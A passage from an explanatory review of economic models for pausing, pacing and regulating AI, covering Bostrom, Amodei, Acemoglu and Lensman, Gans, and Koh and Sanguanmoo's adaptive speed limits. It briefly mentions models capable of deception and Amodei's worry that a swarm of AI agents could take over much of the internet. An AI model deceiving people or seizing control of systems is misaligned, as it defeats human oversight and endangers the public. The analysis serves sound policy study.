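Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate, though. Bostrom expects it to go fastest after companies have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown. On these assumptions, the best policy is often to pause for a few months or years once the system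 is built. It can even be worth speeding up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

He also considers a planner who does not know how dangerous the system is. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current chance of killing everyone. A system with a 20 percent chance of doing so would pass four times out of five, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but a very dangerous system would keep failing. The planner launches early after a run of passes and waits after failures. This policy does better than any fixed launch date, provided that the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

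Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on an assumed burst of safety progress, for which he has no measurements. It also requires companies to stop at the most valuable moment, and he acknowledges that the leader may be only a few months ahead at that point. In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. The short delays therefore answer a narrower question than the one he asked in 2003, because he counts only existing people in deriving them.

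### What the extra time is for

Amodei reached a similar view of timing from experience with AI models. He thinks proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world, and they were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he saw current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Slowing down is part of his three-step plan.

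In the example's terms, Amodei is saying that r was close to zero in 2023 and is now high, which is a coherent reason to change his mind. If the risk halves only every five years, two extra years lower it from 20 to 15 percent, which few people would call a great reduction. If he expects it to halve in two years, the best delay in the example is nearly six years, longer than he asks for. He may think that progress would slow after the first two years, as Bostrom does, or that a longer delay would have too many other drawbacks.

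A weakness of his argument is that it could justify postponing a slowdown every year, since next year's models will presumably teach researchers more than this year's. The best time to slow down is when models are capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour but too weak to do irreparable harm. Amodei thinks this period may be short. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet, and that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. If Amodei is right, Bostrom's advice to hurry now and pause at the end would be dangerous, because the end might come too quickly for anyone to pause.

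Another drawback of pausing too early, Bostrom warns, is that people may conclude the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it would be useful.

### Whether a pause ends in a jump

A common objection to pausing the training of more capable models is that capabilities would jump when the pause ended. Engineers would keep building better chips and researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, and companies could then use all of these improvements at once. Economists and AI researchers call this stored progress an overhang. Bostrom adds that society would have had less chance to adapt to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where governments could no longer control them.

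Part of the reply is that a jump in progress after a pause does not necessarily cancel the benefit of waiting. In another invented example, ten more years of normal progress would lead to superintelligence, and safety work halves the danger of each step every five years. A five-year pause followed by progress at normal speed cuts the total risk roughly in half. If progress runs at double speed after the pause, superintelligence arrives on the original date. The total risk is then a third lower than without a pause if yearly risk is proportional to speed (ζ = 1), because the steps happen later, when researchers are better prepared. If yearly risk rises with the square of speed (ζ = 2), the total is a third higher than without a pause.

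The objection is therefore strong if sudden progress is especially dangerous and the pause ends abruptly. A government could limit the speed of progress after the pause as well as during it. Pacing, which Amodei prefers to a halt, would let less progress build up. The size of the overhang also depends on what else the policy allows. If companies may use all their computing power to serve customers during a halt, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, society can keep adapting to existing models. But companies will keep buying chips, and could switch them to training as soon as the halt ends.

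### Spending money instead of time

A society can also make AI safer by paying for more safety work. Jones (2025) asks how much this is worth if AI is coming anyway. His model has a single moment of danger ten years from now. Without any safety spending, the risk of extinction is 1 percent. Half of this risk is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

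With the value of life that US agencies use, the best policy in Jones's calculation is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. His calculation excludes future generations. Including one as large as the present population raises the best share of GDP to spend to 29.5 percent.

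The effectiveness of spending is largely a guess, so Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn values for the risk, the share of it that can be removed, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it, but at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risks in 2020, around a millionth of world output. They think this is probably a large underestimate, and spending on AI safety has grown since, but the gap is so wide that the case for spending more holds even if Jones's inputs are far off.

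Spending on safety can be worthwhile even when delay is not. At the 1 percent risk that Jones assumes, the best delay for people now alive in the earlier example is zero, because a year of waiting would lose far more lives than it saved. At higher risks, it can be best to do both. If extra funding doubled the pace of safety work in that example, so that the risk halved every two and a half years, the best delay would fall from about 8 years to 6, and the remaining risk would fall from 7 percent to 3.5 percent. Extra funding can speed up some kinds of safety work more than others. More researchers can run more experiments at once, but they can't study a model that nobody has built yet, and some failures may appear only after people have used a system for a long time.

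## Gradual adoption while society waits to learn about harms

In the previous section's models, delay helped when researchers used the time to make AI safer. Delay can also help even if the technology gets no safer, because society may learn whether the danger is real. The main economic model of this idea deals with how fast a new technology should spread across sectors of the economy, so it is more relevant to limits on deployment than to a pause in development.

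### How waiting creates value

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A new technology can be used for two periods. With probability 0.9 it yields 10 per period, and with probability 0.1 it causes a loss of 100 per period. Adoption cannot be reversed. After the first period everyone learns whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody has used it.

Adopting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 per period, or −2 in total. A permanent ban is worth 0, so it would be better if the planner had to choose between the two today. But the planner can also wait one period and adopt only if the technology turns out to be good, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. All of this 9 is option value, which a permanent ban would lose.

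The best choice depends on the size of the possible loss. If the loss were D instead of 100, adopting now would be worth 2 × (9 − 0.1 × D), which is more than the 9 from waiting whenever D is below 45. So if some sectors of an economy could do more damage than others, the safer ones should adopt now and the rest should wait.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman apply this logic to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology, whose quality Q_O grows at rate g_O, or a new one, whose quality Q_N grows at the faster rate g_N. A sector that switches produces αQ_N a year instead of Q_O, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

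With probability μ, the new technology will cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. The paper's examples are mass unemployment, AI-aided cyberattacks and disinformation that harms democracy. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a hazard rate of λ. From then on, any sector i that uses the new technology does damage of δᵢQ_N every year. This damage is larger than what the sector produces, so every sector that can switch back does so. But each sector using the new technology when the disaster arrives has a probability η of being stuck with it forever.

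Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$\mu(t)=\frac{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}+1-\mu_0}$$

where μ₀ is the initial probability. If it starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, it falls to 9 percent after 18 quiet years and to 3 percent after 43.

A sector can switch back freely until the disaster strikes, so the planner can consider one year at a time. Using the new technology this year brings an extra αQ_N − Q_O. The risk, with probability μλη, is that the disaster comes this year and the sector gets stuck. It then loses the option of going back to the old technology, which is worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O), where ρ is the discount rate. (Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate gives the present value of a stream that grows forever.) It also does more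 damage than it produces from then on, at a cost of (δᵢ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N). The sector should use the new technology if

$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta_i-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

If α and η are the same everywhere, sectors differ only in the damage they could do. Solving for δᵢ gives the highest damage the planner should tolerate:

$$L=\alpha+(\rho-g_N)\left[\frac{\alpha-Q_O/Q_N}{\mu\lambda\eta}-\frac{Q_O/Q_N}{\rho-g_O}\right]$$

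Sectors with δᵢ below L should use the new technology, and the others should wait. L rises over time because the new technology's advantage over the old one grows and μ falls. Adoption is therefore gradual, and the most dangerous sectors adopt last.

Adoption also tends to accelerate, which economists call a convex path. L depends mainly on 1/μ, so each time the chance of a disaster halves, the planner can tolerate roughly twice as much damage in excess of output. If sectors range evenly from low to high damage, few become safe enough in the early years and many do later. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that learning can instead make adoption fast at first and slower later if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology but not in how much harm they could do.

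### How slow is slow?

For a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and that the discount rate is 4 percent. The new technology starts at the same quality as the old one and grows at either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. On these assumptions, they find that full adoption should take about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Their formula gives these dates:

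| | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | year 18 | year 9 |
| Half of sectors have adopted | year 35 | year 48 |
| All sectors have adopted | year 43 | year 59 |

The planner should start adopting the faster-growing technology earlier because it soon outperforms the old one. But from about year 22, fewer sectors should be using it than if it grew slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman call this result surprising and give two reasons for it. First, damage grows with the technology's quality, so a sector stuck with it does more and more harm. The present value of permanent damage is 71 times its first-year value in the slower case and 500 times in the faster case. Second, faster growth moves more of the benefits into the distant future, where a few years of delay make little difference. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the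 planner should hardly adopt the technology at all.

The next table shows how many years should pass before every sector adopts the technology, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 59 |
| New technology starts out 20% better than the old one | 35 | 57 |
| Initial chance of disaster is 2%, not 20% | 14 | 23 |
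| Discount rate is 5%, not 4% | 36 | 32 |
| Stuck sectors can switch back after 20 years | 25 | 15 |

Full adoption takes more than a decade in every row, so the case for gradual adoption holds up fairly well. The case for adopting a faster-growing technology more slowly is much weaker. It disappears if the discount rate rises by one point or if society can free itself from a harmful technology within 20 years. It also depends on damage growing with capability. According to the online appendix, if damage stays constant, faster growth calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker in both cases.

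Acemoglu and Lensman think it is more natural to assume that AI's potential damage grows as the technology improves, because a model that writes better also produces better disinformation. That seems right for disinformation and cyberattacks, but less so for another of their examples, the harm language models may do to learning in schools. Once a model can do all of a student's homework, a better one can hardly do more harm. They also find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

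The 20 percent is a weak input too. Acemoglu and Lensman started with the median existential risk that AI experts gave in a survey, about 10 percent, and doubled it to cover lesser harms. But switching half of all sectors back to older software would not undo an existential catastrophe, and nobody has measured the probability of the lesser harms. The model also requires the growth rate to stay below the discount rate, since the value of the future would otherwise be infinite. It therefore cannot be used for growth of 10 or 30 percent a year, which the extinction models considered.

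### Why firms adopt too early and in the wrong order

A private firm compares the same gains and losses as the planner but counts only the damage it bears itself. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume this is the square root of the full damage, so a firm that could do damage of 5 counts only 2.2. The formula then implies that the last firms adopt about 13 years too early in the slower case and 19 years too early in the faster one. Firms in the model cannot adopt too late, because they keep everything they produce and nobody else benefits from their experience.

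Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. In an invented example based on the slower case, social media platforms could do damage of 5 but would bear only 1 of it, while hospitals could do damage of 2 and would bear all of it. The planner would let hospitals adopt in year 29 and platforms in year 43. Without intervention, hospitals still adopt in year 29, but platforms adopt in year 18, before everyone else.

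A tax set separately for each sector could fix this. It would equal the expected damage that the firm ignores:

$$\tau_i=\mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta_i-\gamma_i}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N$$

Here γᵢ is the damage the firm bears. For the platforms in this example, the tax would be 66 percent of output in year 18 and fall to 20 percent by year 43, when adoption becomes worthwhile. In the faster case, the tax in year 9 would be nearly seven times the platforms' output, which amounts to a ban.

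A uniform tax can't change the order of adoption. It adds the same cost everywhere, so platforms, which bear less of the damage, still adopt before hospitals. A tax high enough to delay platforms until year 43 would delay hospitals even longer. If firms would adopt in exactly the reverse of the right order, the best uniform tax delays every sector until the same date, when they all adopt at once. A uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that could do the most damage also bear the most damage themselves.

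Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose letting sectors below a chosen level of potential damage adopt at any time, while the others must wait until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, a term that usually refers to supervised trials. In the two-sector example, barring only the platforms until year 43 gives the best possible result. In an economy with many sectors, the policy would fall short of the best possible result, because the date would be too late for some barred sectors and too early for others. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that if α and η are the same in every sector and every firm ignores part of the damage, some limit of this kind is better than no regulation. They add, without proof, that combining it with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone.

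The regulator needs to know roughly which uses could do the most harm. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this realistic and point to the European Union's proposed AI Act, which singled out high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Ranking uses roughly is easier than setting an exact tax for every sector. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, give another reason to prefer a firm limit to a tax: the limit protects the public even when the regulator does not know what developers have learned about the harms.

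Enforcement may be the harder problem. A government can inspect hospitals and large platforms, but a general-purpose model can do the same work in both, and its provider may not know what a customer is using it for.

### Learning without using

In the slower case, no sector uses the new technology for 18 years, yet the estimated chance of a disaster falls by more than half. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this early learning "lab learning" and finds that the case for delay weakens when harms appear only in real use. Laboratory tests can reveal whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but are much less likely to reveal how ten years of AI tutoring affects children.

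In the model, the technology also improves at the same rate when nobody uses it. In practice, AI companies fund much of their research with money from customers or from investors who expect customers, so 18 years without sales would probably slow progress. Slower progress would reduce the technology's potential damage but also its benefits, and the model omits that loss.

A period without harm may also be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies. The formula keeps the hazard rate constant as the technology becomes more capable, so a safe decade with weak systems counts as much as a safe decade with strong ones. This conflicts with Amodei's view that researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023 about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, society should become more confident only as it gains experience with systems about as capable as those it plans to adopt.

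Companies have not waited. If the model's timeline starts in 2023, no sector should adopt AI before 2032. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) gives 62 percent of the technology companies in that stock index an adoption score of 4 or 5 for 2025. Technology companies made up 67 percent of all companies with those scores, so adoption was at least uneven across sectors. It is hard to tell whether adoption began in the right sectors, because the study does not measure potential harm and technology companies sell their products to every other sector. Much of what society now learns about AI's harms comes from this use, so the assumption that learning does not depend on use fits the present less well than it fitted 2023.

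### Cowen's criticisms

In a July 2023 post on his blog *Marginal Revolution*, the economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the first version of the paper because it set out which assumptions a case for slowing AI might need. He then listed three considerations that favour going faster.

Early use, especially if it is selective, may help people learn. In the two-period illustration, suppose the truth comes out only if somebody uses the technology, and a trial in 1 percent of the economy is enough to reveal it. The trial would lose 0.02 on average and preserve nearly all of the 9. In the version Cowen read, Acemoglu and Lensman had already conceded that early adoption may teach people about the danger or about safe use, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. They repeat the point in the published paper but leave the analysis to future work, and the appendix does not address it. They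 add that early adoption may also increase the risk. Cowen's point does not support rapid adoption everywhere, because a small trial can supply the information while most of the economy waits.

Cowen also points to rival nations with "less aligned" values and less reliable safety procedures. Neither the paper nor its appendix addresses this, because the model has a single planner and no foreign countries. A rival weakens the case for waiting if its AI would also harm other countries, for instance through cyberattacks, because a country that waits gives up the benefits and still suffers some of the harm. If the harm stays within the country that adopts, as it might with AI in schools, waiting becomes more attractive because other countries can learn from the rival's experience.

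His remaining worry is that a central regulator could make the technology more dangerous, for example by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. The paper does not address this either, because it assumes the regulator can always see and stop a forbidden use. The worry applies more to a general ban than to the limits that Acemoglu and Lensman propose, because developers who can still sell to hospitals and shops have less reason to work in secret. But an operator in a barred sector could still download an open model and run it secretly, and the most harmful uses would then be the hardest to observe.

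Cowen also thinks economists should explain the risk of serious harm as a result of what people and firms do, instead of taking it as given. In the model, the chance of a disaster is the same however well society prepares. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. A government that spent the waiting years strengthening its cyberdefences could then let the most dangerous sectors adopt earlier than the formula allows.

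## Trial release and speed limits when use itself teaches

Cowen's point about early use can reverse the case for waiting. In the previous section's two-period example (a gain of 10 per period with probability 0.9, a loss of 100 with probability 0.1), waiting was worth 9 because time alone revealed whether adoption would bring the gain or the loss. If only use reveals this, the planner learns nothing by waiting and would never adopt, so waiting is worth nothing.

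A small trial recovers most of the lost value. Suppose that one period of use at 5 percent of full scale is enough to reveal whether the technology is safe. The trial loses 0.05 on average in the first period. In the second period, everybody adopts the technology if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. If it is harmful, the 5 percent who took part are stuck with it, for an average loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The total is 9 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 8.45.

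| Policy in the first period | Value if adoption is permanent | Value if adoption is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Trial at 5 percent | 8.45 | 8.95 |
| Release to everybody | −2 | 8 |

Releasing the technology to everybody is worth nearly as much as a trial if people can drop it after bad news, but is the worst choice in the table if they can't. The trial does well either way, but only because the example assumes that 5 percent of full scale is enough to learn from.

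### When learning favours faster adoption

Learning is harder in Gans's two-period model, where the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts. If 5 percent of the economy adopts in a trial and no harm appears, the estimated chance of harm falls only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. Adoption has a positive expected value only if that chance is below 9.1 percent, so the trial is too small to change the planner's decision. The planner needs much wider use to learn anything useful.

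The next table applies his model to the example, without discounting, and shows how many people should adopt in the first period at different initial chances of harm.

| Initial chance of harm | Nobody can learn | Use teaches, adoption reversible | Use teaches, adoption permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.8% | Everybody | Everybody | Everybody |
| 4.8% to 9.1% | Everybody | Everybody | Between half and all |
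| 9.1% to 10.8% | Nobody | Everybody | 41% to 50% |
| 10.8% to 16.7% | Nobody | Everybody | Nobody |
| Above 16.7% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn makes the planner more willing to release the technology. At a 15 percent chance of harm, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period because the knowledge gained is worth more than that loss in the second. When adoption is permanent, the chance to learn leads an optimistic planner to hold some of the technology back instead of releasing it to everybody, and a moderately pessimistic one to try it on part of the economy instead of refusing it. At the original 10 percent chance of harm, the best first step is 45 percent of full scale, and the plan is worth only 1.03, compared with 8 if adoption were reversible.

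Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of Gans's argument, leaves out the distinction between reversible and permanent adoption. According to the summary, there is no reason to delay when only real-world use can reveal harms, but in Gans's model that is true only if adoption is reversible. If it is permanent, a planner who thinks the chance of harm is 7 percent should still start by allowing AI in only about two thirds of the economy.

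The value of a trial release therefore depends heavily on whether a government could withdraw the AI system. A provider can switch off a model that it hosts, but by then customers may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Politics can also make a release permanent. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group that gains strength as the industry grows. A release that officials could undo after six months may be politically impossible to undo after five years.

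Gans also finds that preparing for harm and learning about it early can be substitutes. If better cyberdefences cut the possible loss in the example from 100 to 50, releasing the technology to everyone would have a positive expected value from the start, so the planner would have less need for early information.

### How many people should take part

Gans assumes that every additional user is equally informative. Early users probably reveal more than later ones, who mostly repeat what others have already done. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this in a model with a single developer, who can release an AI system to everybody or try it on a limited group first. Either way, the developer can withdraw it in the second period. A trial with n users produces useful information with probability

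$$\pi(n)=\left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the more the first few users reveal. Suppose that one period of use by the whole population has an expected loss of L, and that an answer is worth G. If n and κ are shares of the population, the best size for the trial is

$$n^*=\kappa\left(\frac{\alpha G}{\kappa L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

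or κ, if the formula gives a larger number.

Suppose α is one half and certainty requires the whole population. With the original possible loss of 100, use by everybody brings an average net loss of 1 in the first period, and an answer is worth 9, so the trial should include everybody. If the possible loss is 190, the average net loss rises to 10. The best trial then covers 20 percent of the population, has a 45 percent chance of producing an answer and is worth about 2. If the possible loss is 1,000, the best trial covers a quarter of one percent of the population and is worth 0.22.

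In this model, some trial is always worthwhile because the first few users reveal so much. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that this is no longer always true if a trial has a fixed cost. In the illustration, a fixed cost of 0.3 would rule out testing the most dangerous technology.

The model also assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for political polarisation or fraud, but not for a system that could help a single user make a pandemic virus. A trial of such a system with a thousand randomly chosen users might carry much of the danger of a full release. A developer would have to choose the users carefully, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a real example of trial release. But developers learn little about what criminals would do with an AI system by watching vetted organisations use it to fix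 security flaws.

Without regulation, developers in the model run trials that are too large, or skip them, because they bear only part of the harm to others. With a possible loss of 190, a developer who bore half of it would release the system to everybody, while the planner would release it to only 20 percent of people. Developers may also be more optimistic than the rest of society. The gap between the developer's choice and the planner's widens if users overlook harm to themselves, such as a weaker memory from relying on a chatbot, because they will then pay too much for the system.

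### Liability, taxes and required trials

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would solve the problem if they agreed with society about the risk and could afford to pay. Suppose the system in the original example sells for 10 at full scale and causes 110 in damage if it is harmful. A developer who shares society's estimate of a 10 percent chance of harm expects to pay 11 in damages and lose 1 from a full release, the same loss society expects. A developer who puts the chance at 5 percent expects a profit of 4.5 and releases the system to everybody.

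Limited liability, which stops damages from exceeding what a company can pay, weakens the incentive even when everybody agrees about the risk. If damages are capped at the revenue of 10, the developer earns 10 when the system is safe and breaks even when it is harmful. Its expected profit from a full release is 9.

A tax on expected harm, due before anyone knows the outcome, does not depend on the developer's ability to pay for a disaster. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that the tax must also correct for the developer's optimism, because an optimistic developer overestimates how likely a trial is to lead to a profitable release. The regulator would need to know what the developer privately believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. If the tax can't exceed revenue, it can also fail to discourage larger trials. In the example, the tax would be 11 but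 the developer would pay only 10, so a larger trial would cost it nothing extra.

The paper therefore favours a required trial followed by a decision on approval. The regulator lets low-risk systems go straight to market. For riskier ones, it limits the number of users, studies the results and then either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. Every developer in the model wants a larger trial than is best for society, so they all go up to the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to find out what they believe. The policy also works when liability is limited.

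Guerreiro and colleagues add that if a release is irreversible, the regulator should either allow or forbid it. They reach this result by giving the second period no weight, which is too strong an assumption. In the example with permanent adoption, the 5 percent who took part in the trial could not reverse their adoption, but the other 95 percent could still use what the trial revealed. The trial was worth 8.45, compared with zero for a ban.

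Liability still suits cases in which developers know much more than regulators, the two sides roughly agree about the danger, and courts can measure the harm and trace it to a particular system. Guerreiro and colleagues think the American reliance on liability fits those conditions better, while the European Union's mix of bans and supervised testing fits better when developers and regulators seriously disagree about the danger.

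Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's confidence in required trials is fairly new. In the 2023 version of their paper, the developer chooses how novel the system will be, and more novelty brings more uncertainty. Testing and approval do not guarantee the best outcome in that version, because a regulator who controls only the release of a system can't make the developer build the right one. In the 2026 version, required trials achieve the best outcome partly because the model takes the system as given.

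### What a trial can miss

Supervised trials already exist in finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little evidence about whether these schemes are good policy. Studies show benefits for the companies that take part, but not whether regulation has improved or whether the new products have helped anybody else. Financial sandboxes typically relax the rules for participants, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues propose restricting developers who would otherwise release more widely. Allen's finding therefore doesn't test their proposal directly, but it suggests that regulators won't necessarily learn much from a trial.

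A trial may also be too small to reveal harms that spread through a whole society. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, give the example of the painkiller OxyContin, which passed its clinical trials and then played a central part in the American opioid epidemic. Illegal substitutes soon became widespread, so controls on legal use came too late. Wide use of AI in schools or hiring could also cause harms that no group of test users would reveal.

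Callander and Li study innovations that are hard to reverse and that nobody can test on a small scale. In their model, firms already know how good the innovation is, and the regulator has to rely on what they say. New entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so they would recommend even a bad one. The regulator can believe the established firm, which profits from the existing market and will support the innovation only if it expects to win the new market and earn more there. With ten equally capable firms, the established firm supports the innovation at most one time in ten. More competition therefore makes approval less likely, and society loses good innovations.

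This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about AI companies racing to release their systems. The results differ because a trial in the other economic models produces information that nobody had, while Callander and Li's regulator has to rely on what firms already know and may misrepresent. Both problems probably occur with AI. Companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but they can't know in advance how ten years of use will affect society. Callander and Li exclude cases in which firms can give the regulator hard evidence, so test results that outsiders can check would ease the problem they describe.

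### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* covers the more general case in which a government may have to take many steps instead of running one trial, and may learn both from use and from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a technology by its level, which never falls and can stand for how far a firm has developed it or how widely people use it. Raising the level benefits society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is dangerous.

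Evidence about a technology depends on how widely and how long it is used. Two years of use by 1 percent of the population may reveal slow harms, while one month of use by half the population may reveal rare ones, so neither trial provides all the evidence the other does. Some side effects may appear only after many people have used the technology for a long time, and new evidence can change the meaning of earlier results. The model allows for all these possibilities. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, evidence accumulates only with time, regardless of how many people use the technology.

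The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and may know much more. If society's payoff is v, the firm's payoff is g(v), where g is increasing and convex, with g(0) = 0. Because g is convex, the firm gives gains more weight relative to losses than society does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call their revisable cap on the level an adaptive speed limit. In the model it takes the form of an extreme tax:

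$$\phi_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \ell_t\le\bar\ell_t\\ \infty & \text{if } \ell_t>\bar\ell_t\end{cases}$$

Here ℓₜ is the level the firm chooses at date t, and the same letter with a bar is the cap. The firm pays nothing below the cap and can't go above it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the project itself with only its own information. In the example with permanent adoption, the cap would be 5 percent in the first period, then rise to 100 percent after good news or stay at 5 percent after bad news.

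### Why the cap gives the best guarantee

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem, the regulator does not know what the firm might learn or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. No rule the regulator could choose, including complicated taxes based on everything the firm has done so far, guarantees society a higher expected payoff in the worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

The firm might know nothing beyond what the regulator knows, and then no rule can do better than the regulator's own best plan, which is worth 8.45 in the example. Under the cap, society never gets less than this. If the firm always goes up to the cap, it follows the regulator's plan and society gets exactly 8.45. If it stops earlier, it must have a reason to expect harm. Because the firm is less cautious than society, society would also want to stop if it had the firm's information.

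Suppose the firm privately learns before the trial whether the technology is dangerous, and bears a tenth of any harm. If the technology is dangerous, the firm never starts, so society avoids the damage from the trial and the value of the policy rises from 8.45 to 9.45. A tax below the cap could reduce this gain, because the firm might stop to avoid the tax even when it knew the technology was safe.

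The cap itself protects against false confidence. *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, shows that learning a little about a technology can be worse than learning nothing. Suppose a technology has a 60 percent chance of being harmful, and a firm that bears a tenth of the harm must release it to everybody or not at all. The firm would refuse, because it would release the technology only if the chance were below 50 percent. If a quiet period then lowers the estimate to 49 percent, the firm releases it, although society would want it to wait until the chance was below 9.1 percent.

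Releasing AI to learn about its risks helps society only if somebody stops the release from growing faster than the evidence justifies. This weakens an argument AI companies often make. Guerreiro and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the only way to deal with the risks is to "ship product and learn".

### Why the regulator would keep to it

A rule can look good in advance and still fail because the regulator later wants to change it. Economists call a rule time-consistent if this never happens. Koh and Sanguanmoo define this to mean that, whatever has happened so far, no other rule for the remaining periods does at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. They prove in their second theorem that when the level can take only a finite number of values, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case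 guarantee.

Any rule with the same guarantee must have the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net penalty. It can differ only in what the firm pays or receives on the way. For example, a regulator might charge a fee when the firm reaches 3 percent of full scale and promise to refund it at 5 percent. Once the firm has paid, the refund rewards it for expanding further, even if it has just discovered a danger. The regulator would then prefer to pay the refund whether or not the firm continues, so it has a reason to abandon its own rule.

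The speed limit contains no such promises. If the firm stops below the cap, the regulator can infer that the firm has seen bad news and has no reason to offer better terms to restart the project. The firm therefore can't win a looser limit by threatening to stop. If the firm is at the cap, the regulator's own evidence supports keeping it there.

This result is reassuring about one kind of broken promise, but it assumes the regulator's goals stay the same. A new government might care more about growth, or the interest group that Callander describes might persuade officials to raise the cap without new evidence.

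### What the theorems leave open

Under the theorems, the right cap depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger, and the guarantee offers no protection if that estimate is wrong. In the example with permanent adoption, a regulator who thinks the chance of harm is 10 percent should start with a cap of 5 percent of full scale, while one who thinks it is 1 percent should allow everybody to adopt at once. Both policies follow the theorem, but if the true chance is 10 percent, the second is worth −2. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about the cap, even if they accept the mathematics.

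Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that a strict limit is needed now. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They also show that their results still hold if waiting lets researchers make the technology safer, provided that harms are no easier to repair at higher levels. The regulator would then also have to estimate how fast safety improves, and earlier sections showed that such estimates are largely guesswork.

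Nor do the theorems explain how to measure the level, or whether a government should cap development, deployment or both.

The guarantee also depends on firms being less cautious than society. A company that bears the full cost of an accident but captures only a small share of the public benefit may go too slowly, and a cap can't make it go faster. Finally, the model contains only one firm, so the guarantee does not cover rivals beyond the regulator's reach.

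## What rivals do when one country slows

A cap binds only the companies a government can reach, so a country that slows may still face a dangerous system built elsewhere. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, so researchers study the problem with game theory.

### When stopping is in a country's own interest

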